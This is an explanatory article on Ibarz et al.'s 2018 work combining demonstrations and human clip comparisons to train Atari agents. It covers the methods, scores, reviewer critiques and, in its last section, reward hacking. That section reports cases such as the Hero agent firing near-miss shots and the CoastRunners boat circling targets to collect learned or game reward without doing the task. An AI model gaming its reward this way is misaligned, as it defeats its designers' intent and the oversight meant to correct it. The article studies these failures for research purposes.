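# Ibarz et al. (2018): Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari

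## Two ways to train a game-playing agent without its score, 2017 to early 2018

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and four colleagues at the AI laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI trained programs to play nine Atari video games without showing them the score. Each program first learned to imitate recordings of a person playing. It then improved by training to maximize a reward that a neural network had learned from judgments about which of two short clips of play was better. Both methods dated from 2017.

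### Rewards, and tasks that lack them

The setting is reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation (in a video game, the picture on the screen) and chooses an action (a move of the joystick). The rule it uses to choose is its policy. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher when things have gone well. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as it can over time. Most algorithms discount later rewards. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a point received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now.

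Somebody has to write the reward function, the formula that produces those numbers, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and "a well-scrambled egg" is hard to define in those terms. A rough substitute is easy to write, but the agent then maximizes the substitute instead of what its designers wanted. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed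 into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The possible remedies Clark and Amodei listed included learning from demonstrations and learning from human feedback.

People can often recognize good behavior that they could not put into a formula, and the standard example is a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated robot do one. A second robot, which learned from about 900 human judgments given in less than an hour, did a more elegant backflip.

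### Why Atari

Unlike a task such as scrambling eggs with a robot, Atari games have a built-in score, which makes them useful for testing methods that train agents without one. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, released software that turns games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, into reinforcement learning problems. The agent observes a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high and chooses among 18 joystick actions, and its reward is usually the change in the score from one moment to the next. Researchers can withhold the score throughout training and then use it to measure how well the agent plays. They can also use it to build a simulated annotator, a program that compares two clips by checking which one earned more points, so that an experiment can collect thousands of judgments without taking up any human time.

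The games print the score on the screen, so Christiano and colleagues blacked it out. They also withheld the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game, since those partly reveal how the agent is doing.

The true score, meaning the game's own points, is also an imperfect measure of how well an agent plays. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) noted in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can accumulate points by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the goal. The score used to evaluate agents can therefore have the same problem as the score in CoastRunners.

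Agents trained with the score have improved a lot since then. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual set. Researchers still use the games as a test. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general vision-language models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 20 of them. Agents trained on a single game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games for which such agents were available.

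### Learning from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues, a joint OpenAI and DeepMind team that included three of the six later authors, replaced the written reward function with a reward model. This is a neural network that takes in the last four frames of the game and puts out a single number, its prediction of the reward. Training consists of three processes that run side by side:

1. The agent plays, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
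2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's play and sends them to an annotator, who compares them. In the Atari experiments a clip lasted 25 agent steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. A training program fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the first process uses the updated model.

The annotators were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions told them to play the game for five minutes and then pick the clip "in which better things happen". For example, shooting an enemy ship is better than being shot by one. They were to ignore how the agent got into its situation, so a clip was not better just because it showed a more advanced level. Each screen offered four buttons, which *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reproduces: left is better, right is better, a tie, or can't tell. The system discarded pairs marked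 "can't tell". A typical comparison took three to five seconds.

To get from such answers to a reward, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the annotator behaves as if each clip had a hidden total value, and prefers the clip with the higher total more often the larger the gap. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. Then the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is

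P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings use the same idea. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents Bradley-Terry as the standard basis for a reward model.

Training then needs a measure of how badly the predictions fit the answers. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

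loss = −[μ(A) · log P(A over B) + μ(B) · log P(B over A)]

Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the annotator chose A, and the reverse if the annotator chose B. Both are one half for a tie. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss over the stored comparisons.

Suppose the reward model predicts 0.08 for every step of clip A and 0.04 for every step of clip B. Over 25 steps, the sums are 2 and 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the probability that the annotator prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Annotators make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that any given answer is random. Half of the random answers would favor A, so the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 0.71. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −log 0.71, about 0.35. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is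 −log 0.29, about 1.23, and training lowers the predicted rewards in clip A and raises those in clip B.

The 10 percent allowance makes little difference here, but it matters a lot when the two sums are far apart. If they differ by 10, one careless click on the wrong clip would produce a loss of about 10 under the plain formula. With the allowance, the loss cannot exceed 3, so a single mistake cannot distort the whole model.

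The learned rewards have no natural unit. Only the difference between the two sums enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every step changes no prediction. Doubling every reward does change the predictions (sums of 4 and 2 give 0.88, where 2 and 1 gave 0.73), so comparisons carry some information about size, but that information comes from how often the annotator errs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a 2022 paper on what such data can reveal, explains that errors of the kind the formula assumes reveal how large the differences in reward are, while error-free comparisons reveal only an order. The simulated annotator makes no errors, so it gives the same answer for 11 points against 10 as for 100 against 10.

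The overall scale of the rewards does not change which policy is best, but it strongly affects training, because settings such as the learning rate suit rewards of a certain size. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the reward model's output on Atari to a standard deviation of 0.05. They could equally have changed those settings instead.

The team tested the method on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each, and the results varied. Most of the agents learned a substantial amount. On Beamrider and Pong, 3,300 answers from the simulated annotator were enough to match or come close to an agent that saw the true score. On Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on simulated answers never came that close. With human annotators, the agent failed to clear the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On Enduro, a driving game,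 the agent trained by human annotators did better than the one that saw the score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the same type of algorithm learned little from the score, while human annotators tended to favor any progress toward overtaking.

These results required human feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which the team priced at $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. But people had to keep making comparisons during training, because a reward model fitted only to early play could lead the agent into bizarre behavior.

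### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person playing the game. The simplest way to use one is imitation learning, which trains the policy to choose the same actions as the person, without using a reward. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) combined imitation with reinforcement learning in an algorithm called DQfD.

DQfD learns Q-values. The Q-value Q(s,a) is an estimate of the total discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. If these estimates are good, the agent plays well by picking the action with the highest Q-value. The algorithm improves each estimate by comparing it with what happened next. Suppose the network assigns a Q-value of 5 to moving left. The agent moves left and earns 1 point, and the best action in the new situation also has a Q-value of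 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate should have been 1 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95, so training raises it slightly.

The algorithm stores each step in a replay buffer as a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, and trains on batches drawn from the buffer. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an earlier paper on Q-learning with neural networks, explains that drawing steps at random breaks up these correlations and makes learning steadier. DQfD more often draws steps whose outcomes it predicted badly. It keeps the demonstrations in the buffer permanently, but once the buffer is full, new play overwrites the agent's own older play.

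Before the agent plays at all, DQfD trains on the demonstrations alone, and here ordinary Q-learning runs into trouble. A person playing well takes one action in each situation and leaves the other 17 untried. The network still assigns Q-values to those 17, with no data behind them, and because the update always looks to the highest Q-value in the next situation, it would chase whichever baseless number happened to be largest. Hester and colleagues added a large-margin loss to prevent this:

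J_E = max over a of [Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)] − Q(s,a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin l(a_E,a) is zero for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the demonstrator moved left and the Q-values are 2.0 for left, 1.5 for right and 0.5 for fire, adding the margin makes them 2.0, 2.3 and 1.3. The loss is the largest of these minus the Q-value for left, or 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3. The agent would already have moved left, but the gap is too small, so training continues to raise the Q-value for left and lower the one for right until they are at least 0.8 apart and the loss is zero. The demonstrator's action then has the highest Q-value, so the agent imitates the demonstrator as a by-product.

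Once the agent starts to play, the margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, and the agent can find better moves of its own. Hester and colleagues tested this on 42 Atari games, using three to twelve recorded episodes for each. Over the first million steps, DQfD did better than a similar algorithm without demonstrations in 41 of the games, and in 14 it eventually beat the best demonstration. The difference was starkest in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps and locked doors where points are rare. The agent averaged 0.1 points without demonstrations and about 4,600 with them, still far below the 32,300 points of the demonstrator's worst game.

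However, DQfD had access to the true score and received the points, on a compressed scale, at every step of its own play. The same study included agents that only imitated the demonstrator, and these did worse than the demonstrator in every game.

### What was missing

Ibarz and colleagues thought that last result showed the weakness of demonstrations when no score is available. An agent that copies a person perfectly plays only as well as that person, and it has no signal for learning to play much better. Imitation also requires more skill from people, since they must be able to do the task and not merely judge it.

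Comparisons avoid both limits, but they provide information slowly. Ibarz and colleagues estimate a few hundred bits per hour of human time. Each choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, and they assumed 750 comparisons an hour. An hour of recorded play, at 15 steps a second, contains 54,000 choices among 18 actions. Many of those choices are repetitive, so the raw count overstates the information in demonstrations, but they still provide much more per hour than comparisons do.

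The other problem with comparisons is exploration, which more annotators would not solve. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) estimates that an agent in Montezuma's Revenge has to make about 70 decisions to reach the first key. In the detective game Private Eye, it takes about 600 correctly sequenced decisions to get the gun, an important item in the case. An agent that begins with random moves almost never gets that far. Its clips show a figure wandering or dying, so the simulated annotator finds no points in either clip and declares a tie, and the reward model learns almost nothing about what to aim for. A human annotator can do somewhat better by favoring small signs of progress, as in Enduro, but cannot express a preference for a room that never appears in a clip. A recording of someone fetching the key shows the agent that room from the start.

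## The 2018 method and its scores on nine games

Ibarz and colleagues trained the policy with DQfD and put the reward model from 2017 in place of the true score.

### The training protocol

The team reused the demonstrations of Hester and colleagues, in which an expert game tester played each of the nine games between three and nine times. Training then ran as follows:

1. The agent trains on the demonstrations alone, for 20,000 batches of 32 steps.
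2. The agent plays, and the system cuts 500 pairs of clips at random from its play.
3. The annotator compares the clips in each pair.
4. The reward model trains on the answers, for 50,000 batches of 16 pairs.
5. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, now with rewards from the reward model.
6. The agent plays 100,000 steps, training on the predicted reward as it goes. The annotator compares new clips from that play, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches. This step repeats 500 times, which adds up to 50 million agent steps, or about 39 days of continuous play.

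The agent trains on the demonstrations twice because the reward model is untrained at the start. DQfD's margin loss works without rewards, but its Q-learning loss needs a reward for every step, and an untrained reward model outputs small random numbers. In the first round, the Q-learning loss is therefore mostly noise, though the noise helps keep the network from overfitting the demonstrations. This round still teaches the agent enough to produce clips worth comparing. By the second round, the reward model has trained on 500 comparisons, so the Q-values can begin to reflect which situations in the demonstrations are good.

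Because the reward model keeps changing, Ibarz and colleagues left rewards out of the replay buffer, and their program recomputes the reward each time it draws a step for training. The buffer holds a million steps of the agent's own play, from the last ten iterations, and the reward model changes after each iteration. A stored reward could therefore be ten versions out of date, or hundreds for a demonstration.

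In some runs, the system also generated labels automatically, once, before it first trained the reward model. It matched each of the 1,000 clips of the agent's play in the first 500 pairs with a random demonstration clip and recorded the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 comparisons without taking any human time. These labels are correct if the expert plays better than an agent that has only just started to imitate, which is usually true. Ibarz and colleagues also tried asking for comparisons between two demonstration clips, so that the reward model would train on more of the game, but this did not change performance.

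Ibarz and colleagues dropped two parts of the 2017 method. Christiano and colleagues had trained three reward models at once, drawn ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent the annotator the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In Christiano and colleagues' own tests, choosing pairs this way made results worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing clips at random, and it slowed the reward model's updates, so they used a single model and random clips. They also kept every comparison, whereas the 2017 system kept only the latest 3,000. Since a neural network can easily memorize a few thousand examples, they held back about 37 percent of the comparisons to check for overfitting and added noise to the images.

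As in 2017, the team hid the score and the signals for a lost life or the end of a game, which turned training into one endless game. In every game except Pong, the simulated annotator counted the end of a game as a penalty, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons. At one point, the black patch over the score did not line up exactly between the demonstrations and the agent's own frames, and the agent's scores dropped to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. The team tried adding noise and regularization to make the agent less sensitive to such differences, but this hurt performance significantly.

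### Setups, budgets and human time

Ibarz and colleagues compared four setups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, demonstrations with comparisons, and demonstrations with comparisons and automatic labels. They ran the last three with budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, and repeated each experiment three times. Most of the labels came from a simulated annotator. The largest budget consisted of 500 initial comparisons and 6,300 more collected during training, at a rate that fell from about 50 per iteration to about 5.

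The 2018 setup with comparisons alone used Q-learning, whereas the 2017 experiments used a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly. This change alone had a large effect on scores. With a simulated annotator and the larger budget in each study, the score in Enduro rose from 0 to 1,600, while Beamrider fell from 10,000 to 3,000 and Q\*bert from 13,000 to 5,800. The effect of demonstrations is therefore clearest within the 2018 experiments, where the learning algorithm stays nearly the same.

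Each comparison uses two 25-step clips, so 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7 percent of the agent's experience. At 750 comparisons an hour, this takes about nine hours of human time. Demonstrations were much quicker to collect. The five recordings for Montezuma's Revenge contain 17,949 steps, or 20 minutes of play, and the longest set, for Q\*bert, is about 84 minutes. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

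The team also tried to learn more from each comparison. Because the policy and the reward model both have to learn to interpret the same screen, they tried sharing weights between the two networks, but this made training unstable. Starting the reward model from a network already trained on photographs helped slightly in a few games. A semi-supervised method, which also learns from frames that nobody has judged, brought little improvement and made training less stable. Giving the reward model the agent's actions as well as the screen did not help. The team also replaced ordinary Q-learning with distributional versions, which predict a range of possible returns and should depend less on the scale of the reward, but could not get them to train stably.

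### Scores

The table gives the average scores of the demonstrator, the full method (demonstrations, 6,800 comparisons from the simulated annotator, and automatic labels), and DQfD trained on the true score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Full method | DQfD with true score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
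| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations were decisive in four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Hero, extra comparisons helped only if the agent also had demonstrations. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest label budget outscored one with the largest budget and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved scores significantly, and half gave about the same results as the full set.

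Automatic labels helped in three of those four games, all except Q\*bert. They mattered most in Private Eye, where training on comparisons without them seriously damaged the policy the agent had learned by imitation. Automatic labels did harm in Breakout, where the best strategy is to open a gap at one side of the wall and send the ball through it, so that it bounces behind the wall and destroys many bricks. The demonstrator never did this, and the labels marked the demonstrator's more ordinary play as better.

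Enduro was the only game where demonstrations clearly hurt performance. The expert was not very good at it, and agents outscored the expert in every setup that used comparisons. Extra comparisons raised the score only when agents trained without demonstrations.

The agents failed at Seaquest in every setup. The player controls a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before its air runs out. None of the agents learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues gave two reasons. With the boundaries between games removed, the penalty for running out of air was small, and the agent gained more by continuing to shoot than by taking the time to surface. Comparisons also convey the size of rewards poorly, so the reward model did not learn how much more a full load of rescued divers is worth than a few enemies.

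### How much the headline claims hold up

Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which their method beat imitation. In the abstract, the count is seven of nine. In the results section, Private Eye is the only exception, which would make eight, and the method beat imitation in every condition in six games. In the discussion, the count is seven for a budget of about 1,000 comparisons. These counts probably refer to different setups and budgets, although Ibarz and colleagues do not say which games account for the difference. Six is the safest number because it does not depend on the setup.

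Imitation was also easy to beat in some games. The agents that Hester and colleagues trained by imitation alone scored 366 in Beamrider and −20.4 in Pong. Agents that pick random actions score about 364 and −20.7, according to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). But in Private Eye, imitation alone averaged about 43,000, slightly more than DQfD achieved with the true score.

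The abstract also claims "strictly superhuman performance" in Pong and Enduro. The human is the game tester who recorded the demonstrations. The tester lost at Pong by an average of 8 points, and the best of the three recorded games was a draw. Beating this player is weak evidence of superhuman play, although the Pong agent did play well, since its score of 19 is close to the maximum of 21.

By the same measure, Breakout should count as a third game. The agent scored 85 points, beating both the demonstrator's average of 38 and the best demonstration's 79. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), a paper on a competing method, counts it, for a total of three games out of nine. Ibarz and colleagues do not explain why they left it out. They may have thought a six-point lead over the best demonstration was too small to rely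 on, because Breakout scores varied a lot between runs, depending on whether the agent learned to send the ball behind the wall.

The number of games in which the method beats a human depends on which human it is compared with. The reference player most Atari researchers use scored 14.6 in Pong, 860.5 in Enduro, 30.5 in Breakout, 30,826 in Hero and 13,455 in Q\*bert. The full method beat all five scores, narrowly in Q\*bert. This reference player is not especially strong either. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected world records for 58 games. On a scale where random play is 0 percent and the reference player is 100 percent, the median record was about 4,400 percent. They also point out that a good Enduro agent never loses, so its score grows with the time it is allowed to play. Enduro scores are therefore comparable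 only under the same time limit.

### The simulated annotator

The paper's three reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where it appeared, liked the combination of methods but had doubts about the experiments. One was mainly worried that the agent might be recovering the game's own reward indirectly from the simulated annotator's answers, when the study was supposed to do without that reward. In that case, the reviewer argued, the right comparison is DQfD with access to the true score.

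The last column of the table gives this comparison. In six games, the full method reached between 27 and 79 percent of DQfD's score with true rewards. In Seaquest it reached 4 percent, and in Pong and Private Eye it scored higher than DQfD. The DQfD scores match, after rounding, the results published by Hester and colleagues. Those results are averages over the best three-million-step stretch of training, while the full method's scores come from the end of training, so the comparison somewhat favors DQfD.

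Ibarz and colleagues accepted that the simulated annotator gives their agent indirect access to the true score, but they thought the comparison was unfair because the agent gets feedback on so few of its steps. They wrote that DQfD would do very poorly if it received rewards that rarely, but they reported no results for this. Their reply is reasonable as a point about efficiency, but it does not settle the reviewer's other concern, whether the method works when the judgments come from people. Only the smaller set of runs with human annotators tests that, and those runs did worse in several games.

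Another reviewer asked whether the simulated annotator was too precise to stand in for a person, since it can tell a clip worth 23 points from one worth 24. This happens in Enduro, where points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point. The simulated annotator then prefers one clip where a person would probably see a tie. The reward model did not reproduce preferences based on such small differences. It learned from larger events such as crashes, and that was enough for the agent to play well. In this game, at least, the unrealistic precision does not seem to explain the good result.

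### More demonstrations instead of comparisons

The reviewer who objected to the simulated annotator also asked whether people's time would be better spent recording more demonstrations than comparing clips. Ibarz and colleagues did not test this. Their closest evidence is that half the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them, which suggests that more would add little.

But the nine hours needed for 6,800 comparisons would be enough to record about 27 times as much play of Montezuma's Revenge as the agent received. Going from 10 minutes of recordings to 20 reveals little about what nine hours would do. The usual argument against relying on imitation is that it cannot take an agent far beyond the demonstrator. That argument is also weak in this game, where the demonstrator scored eleven times as much as the agent. It is stronger in Pong and Enduro, where the demonstrator played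 poorly.

Recordings can also be more useful if someone ranks them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* fits a reward model to 12 recordings ranked from worst to best, which takes at most 66 comparisons. The recordings came from partly trained agents and were far worse than the expert's. Even so, the agents trained this way scored 32,346 in Q\*bert and 221 in Breakout, well above the 2018 results. They scored zero in Hero, and also in Montezuma's Revenge when the recordings came from human novices. Ranked recordings therefore look like a low-effort alternative in some games, but not in the hard exploration games where the 2018 method gained most from demonstrations.

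### When demonstrations and comparisons conflict

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected to the way it combines demonstrations with comparisons. Good demonstrations convey a lot about how to do the task, but poor ones "override" the more accurate information from comparisons, as in Enduro. Shah was surprised that demonstrations take priority, since people are probably more reliable as judges than as players, but guessed that the agent might need strong guidance from demonstrations to learn reasonably fast.

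Two of the NeurIPS reviewers had raised the same problem. It follows from the design of DQfD, which gives demonstration steps extra priority when sampling and applies the margin loss to them throughout training. If the reward model assigns a higher reward to overtaking a car where the demonstrator stayed behind it, the margin loss trains the agent to stay behind while the other part of the loss trains it to overtake.

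Ibarz and colleagues had tried phasing out the margin loss gradually during training. The Enduro score rose, as they had hoped, but performance fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, apparently because agents there still needed the demonstrations late in training. Hester and colleagues had similarly found that in the hardest exploration games, DQfD drew on demonstrations more often as training went on, because the agent kept reaching screens it had not seen before.

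No single schedule suited all nine games. Shah suggested using the demonstrations as much as possible, but detecting when they conflict with the comparisons and following the comparisons in those cases, and guessed that this would work well in most Atari games. The phase-out experiment is not evidence against this idea, because it weakened the demonstrations everywhere, not just where they were wrong.

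Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, developed a different method for robots. They use demonstrations to form a rough initial estimate of the reward function, then refine it with comparisons. A poor demonstration makes the initial estimate worse, but later comparisons can correct it because the robot isn't continually forced to copy the demonstrator's actions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a proof that collecting demonstrations before comparisons is the most efficient order for this method. Ibarz and colleagues had used the same order in Atari.

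## How agents exploited the learned reward

A reward model only stands in for the true score, so an agent can earn high predicted reward while playing badly. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent gains high reward through behavior that does not achieve what the designers wanted. The CoastRunners agent exploited the game's own points, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues saw an agent exploit a learned reward.

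### Feedback collected in advance

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, so the reward model learned nothing from the agent's later play. Agents trained this way did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

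Leike and colleagues explained that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to estimate rewards in situations it has no feedback on. If an estimate is too high, training steers the agent toward the wrong behavior. In Pong, a beginner loses almost every point, so the early clips probably taught the reward model a lot about missing the ball and very little about winning a point.

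### Four possible causes of a low score

Ibarz and colleagues distinguished four reasons an agent might score badly. The reward model may fit the comparisons poorly, or the agent may fail to maximize the predicted reward. When the annotators are human, they may also click on the wrong clip or want something other than a high score.

The team first checked how well the reward model fitted the simulated annotator's answers. Even a perfect prediction for a tie (50 percent for each clip) has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so the lowest possible average loss depends on the share of ties. In Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed fairly close to this minimum. In Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, it was 50 to 100 percent above it. In Enduro, it was more than four times the minimum because the reward model did not capture the one-point differences in speed.

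In games where points are rare, a loss near the minimum is weak evidence that the reward model is good. If 90 percent of the pairs are ties, the minimum loss is 0.9 × 0.69, or 0.62. A useless model that predicts the same reward everywhere has a loss of 0.69, only 11 percent higher.

Ibarz and colleagues also compared the predicted rewards with the true score. They fixed the agent and its reward model after a successful run, let the agent play, and added up both over stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps. If the two totals agreed perfectly, apart from a constant and a change of scale, plotting one against the other would give a straight line. With the simulated annotator, the plots came reasonably close to a line in most games, especially over 1,000 steps, so the team ruled out a poorly fitted reward model as the general explanation for low scores.

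The learned reward matched the true reward less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000. In Q\*bert, where the player earns points by covering tiles, the model trained on human comparisons did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two. This made little difference over 1,000 steps, and Hero showed a similar pattern. The plots somewhat favor the simulated annotator because they show its most successful run in each game, whereas there was only one run per game with human annotators.

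Some of the mismatch arises because comparisons convey the size of rewards poorly. If the reward model has learned that 11 points and 100 points both beat 10, it still needs comparisons between 11 and 100 to tell them apart, and it gets these only by chance when clips are chosen at random.

The plots also cover only play by the agent that trained alongside the reward model, which is the kind of play the annotators had judged. A reward model could do well on this test and still assign high rewards to behavior this agent never tried.

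### Training on a frozen reward model

To look for such errors, the team took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a fully trained reward model should make learning easier. The original agent had to start with one that had seen only a few hundred comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that training the agent and the reward model together is not a problem in itself.

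In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. During training, its predicted reward rose sharply while its true score collapsed.

In Hero, the player gets points for shooting spiders. Jan Leike described how the agent exploited the learned reward in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). He said the agent stood very close to a spider and started shooting, then turned around so that the shot went the other way. The reward model assigned a reward as if the shot were about to hit. Because the spider survived, the agent could keep repeating this.

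*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes the other two loopholes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent collected rewards for a move that seemed to lead to grabbing the key, but it never grabbed the key. In Private Eye, it collected rewards for moves that seemed to lead to capturing a suspect.

### Rewards that come too early

In all three games, the reward model assigned reward to something that usually happens just before the agent scores. Comparisons do little to prevent this because each one constrains only a clip's total reward, not when in the clip the reward arrives.

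In an invented example, the agent fires at step 20 of a clip and a spider dies at step 22. An accurate reward model assigns a reward of 2 at step 22 and nothing elsewhere. A faulty one assigns the 2 at step 20 instead, because it rewards firing near a spider. Both predict a total reward of 2 for the clip. When the clip is compared with one where nothing happens, both models give a probability of 0.88 that the annotator prefers the kill and have a loss of 0.13 (leaving out the allowance for random answers), so the comparison does not distinguish between them.

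A clip that contains only the shot or only the hit could reveal the error. But the two events are just two steps apart, so 23 of the 27 possible 25-step clips that include at least one of them include both.

A new agent then trains on the faulty model. If it kills a spider every 50 steps, it earns 20 × 2 = 40 in predicted reward over 1,000 steps. If it stays next to one spider and every 10 steps fires a shot that misses, it earns 100 × 2 = 200. Training favors the second strategy, even though it scores no points in the game.

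Early rewards do not have to be exploitable. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, cite a well-known result that adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Here γ is the discount factor, s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and Φ assigns a number to every situation. Suppose Φ is 2 when a shot is about to hit and 0 otherwise. The agent gains 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, when the shot lines up. If the shot then misses, the agent loses 2 on the next step, which is worth 1.98 after discounting, so the maneuver earns nothing. The faulty reward model has no such penalty. It assigns a reward for the approach and takes nothing back after the miss, probably because the original agent rarely turned away from a spider at the last moment and the annotator therefore saw few clips of it.

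Rewarding an agent before it finishes a task can help when it is just starting to learn. Christiano and colleagues found that simulated robots trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it was positive for all behavior that typically comes before a high reward. But an agent can also learn to collect these early rewards without ever finishing the task.

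Richer training data does not necessarily remove such errors. Michaud and colleagues trained reward models on the true reward at every step of an expert's play, which is far more informative than comparisons. In a small grid world, the agent was supposed to earn 1 for covering a goal block, but the reward model learned to output about 1 whenever no goal block was visible. This was correct as long as the block disappeared only when the agent stood on it, but the model would also have rewarded an agent for destroying the block. Agents trained on it still did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, since they had no way to destroy the block in this world.

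### What online feedback repaired

If annotators keep judging the agent's current behavior, their feedback usually corrects reward errors like the one in Hero. When the agent spends its time on near misses, they show up in the clips that annotators compare. In the invented example, a clip with two near misses has a predicted total of 4 and a clip with one dead spider has a total of 2, so the reward model assigns a probability of 0.88 to the annotator preferring the near misses. When the annotator chooses the dead spider instead, the loss is 2.13, and training lowers the predicted reward for shots that miss. Ibarz and colleagues compared this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that cause it to make errors.

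*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) later used the same idea to correct reward functions written by hand.

Online feedback took time to correct the learned reward. The true score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the labels were wrong. Human annotators compared new clips only about every six hours, and the agent played 1.2 million steps between rounds.

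Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. They concluded that online feedback is effective at preventing it in Atari games, but did not claim this for other tasks.

The experiment supports this conclusion but does not isolate the cause. The published curves show only one run for each of the three games. When the reward model was frozen, the feedback stopped and an untrained agent also replaced the one whose play the annotator had judged. The new agent may have failed because it reached situations that the first agent had rarely visited. Training the original agent further on the frozen model, or giving the new agent fresh feedback, could have separated these explanations, but the paper reports neither test.

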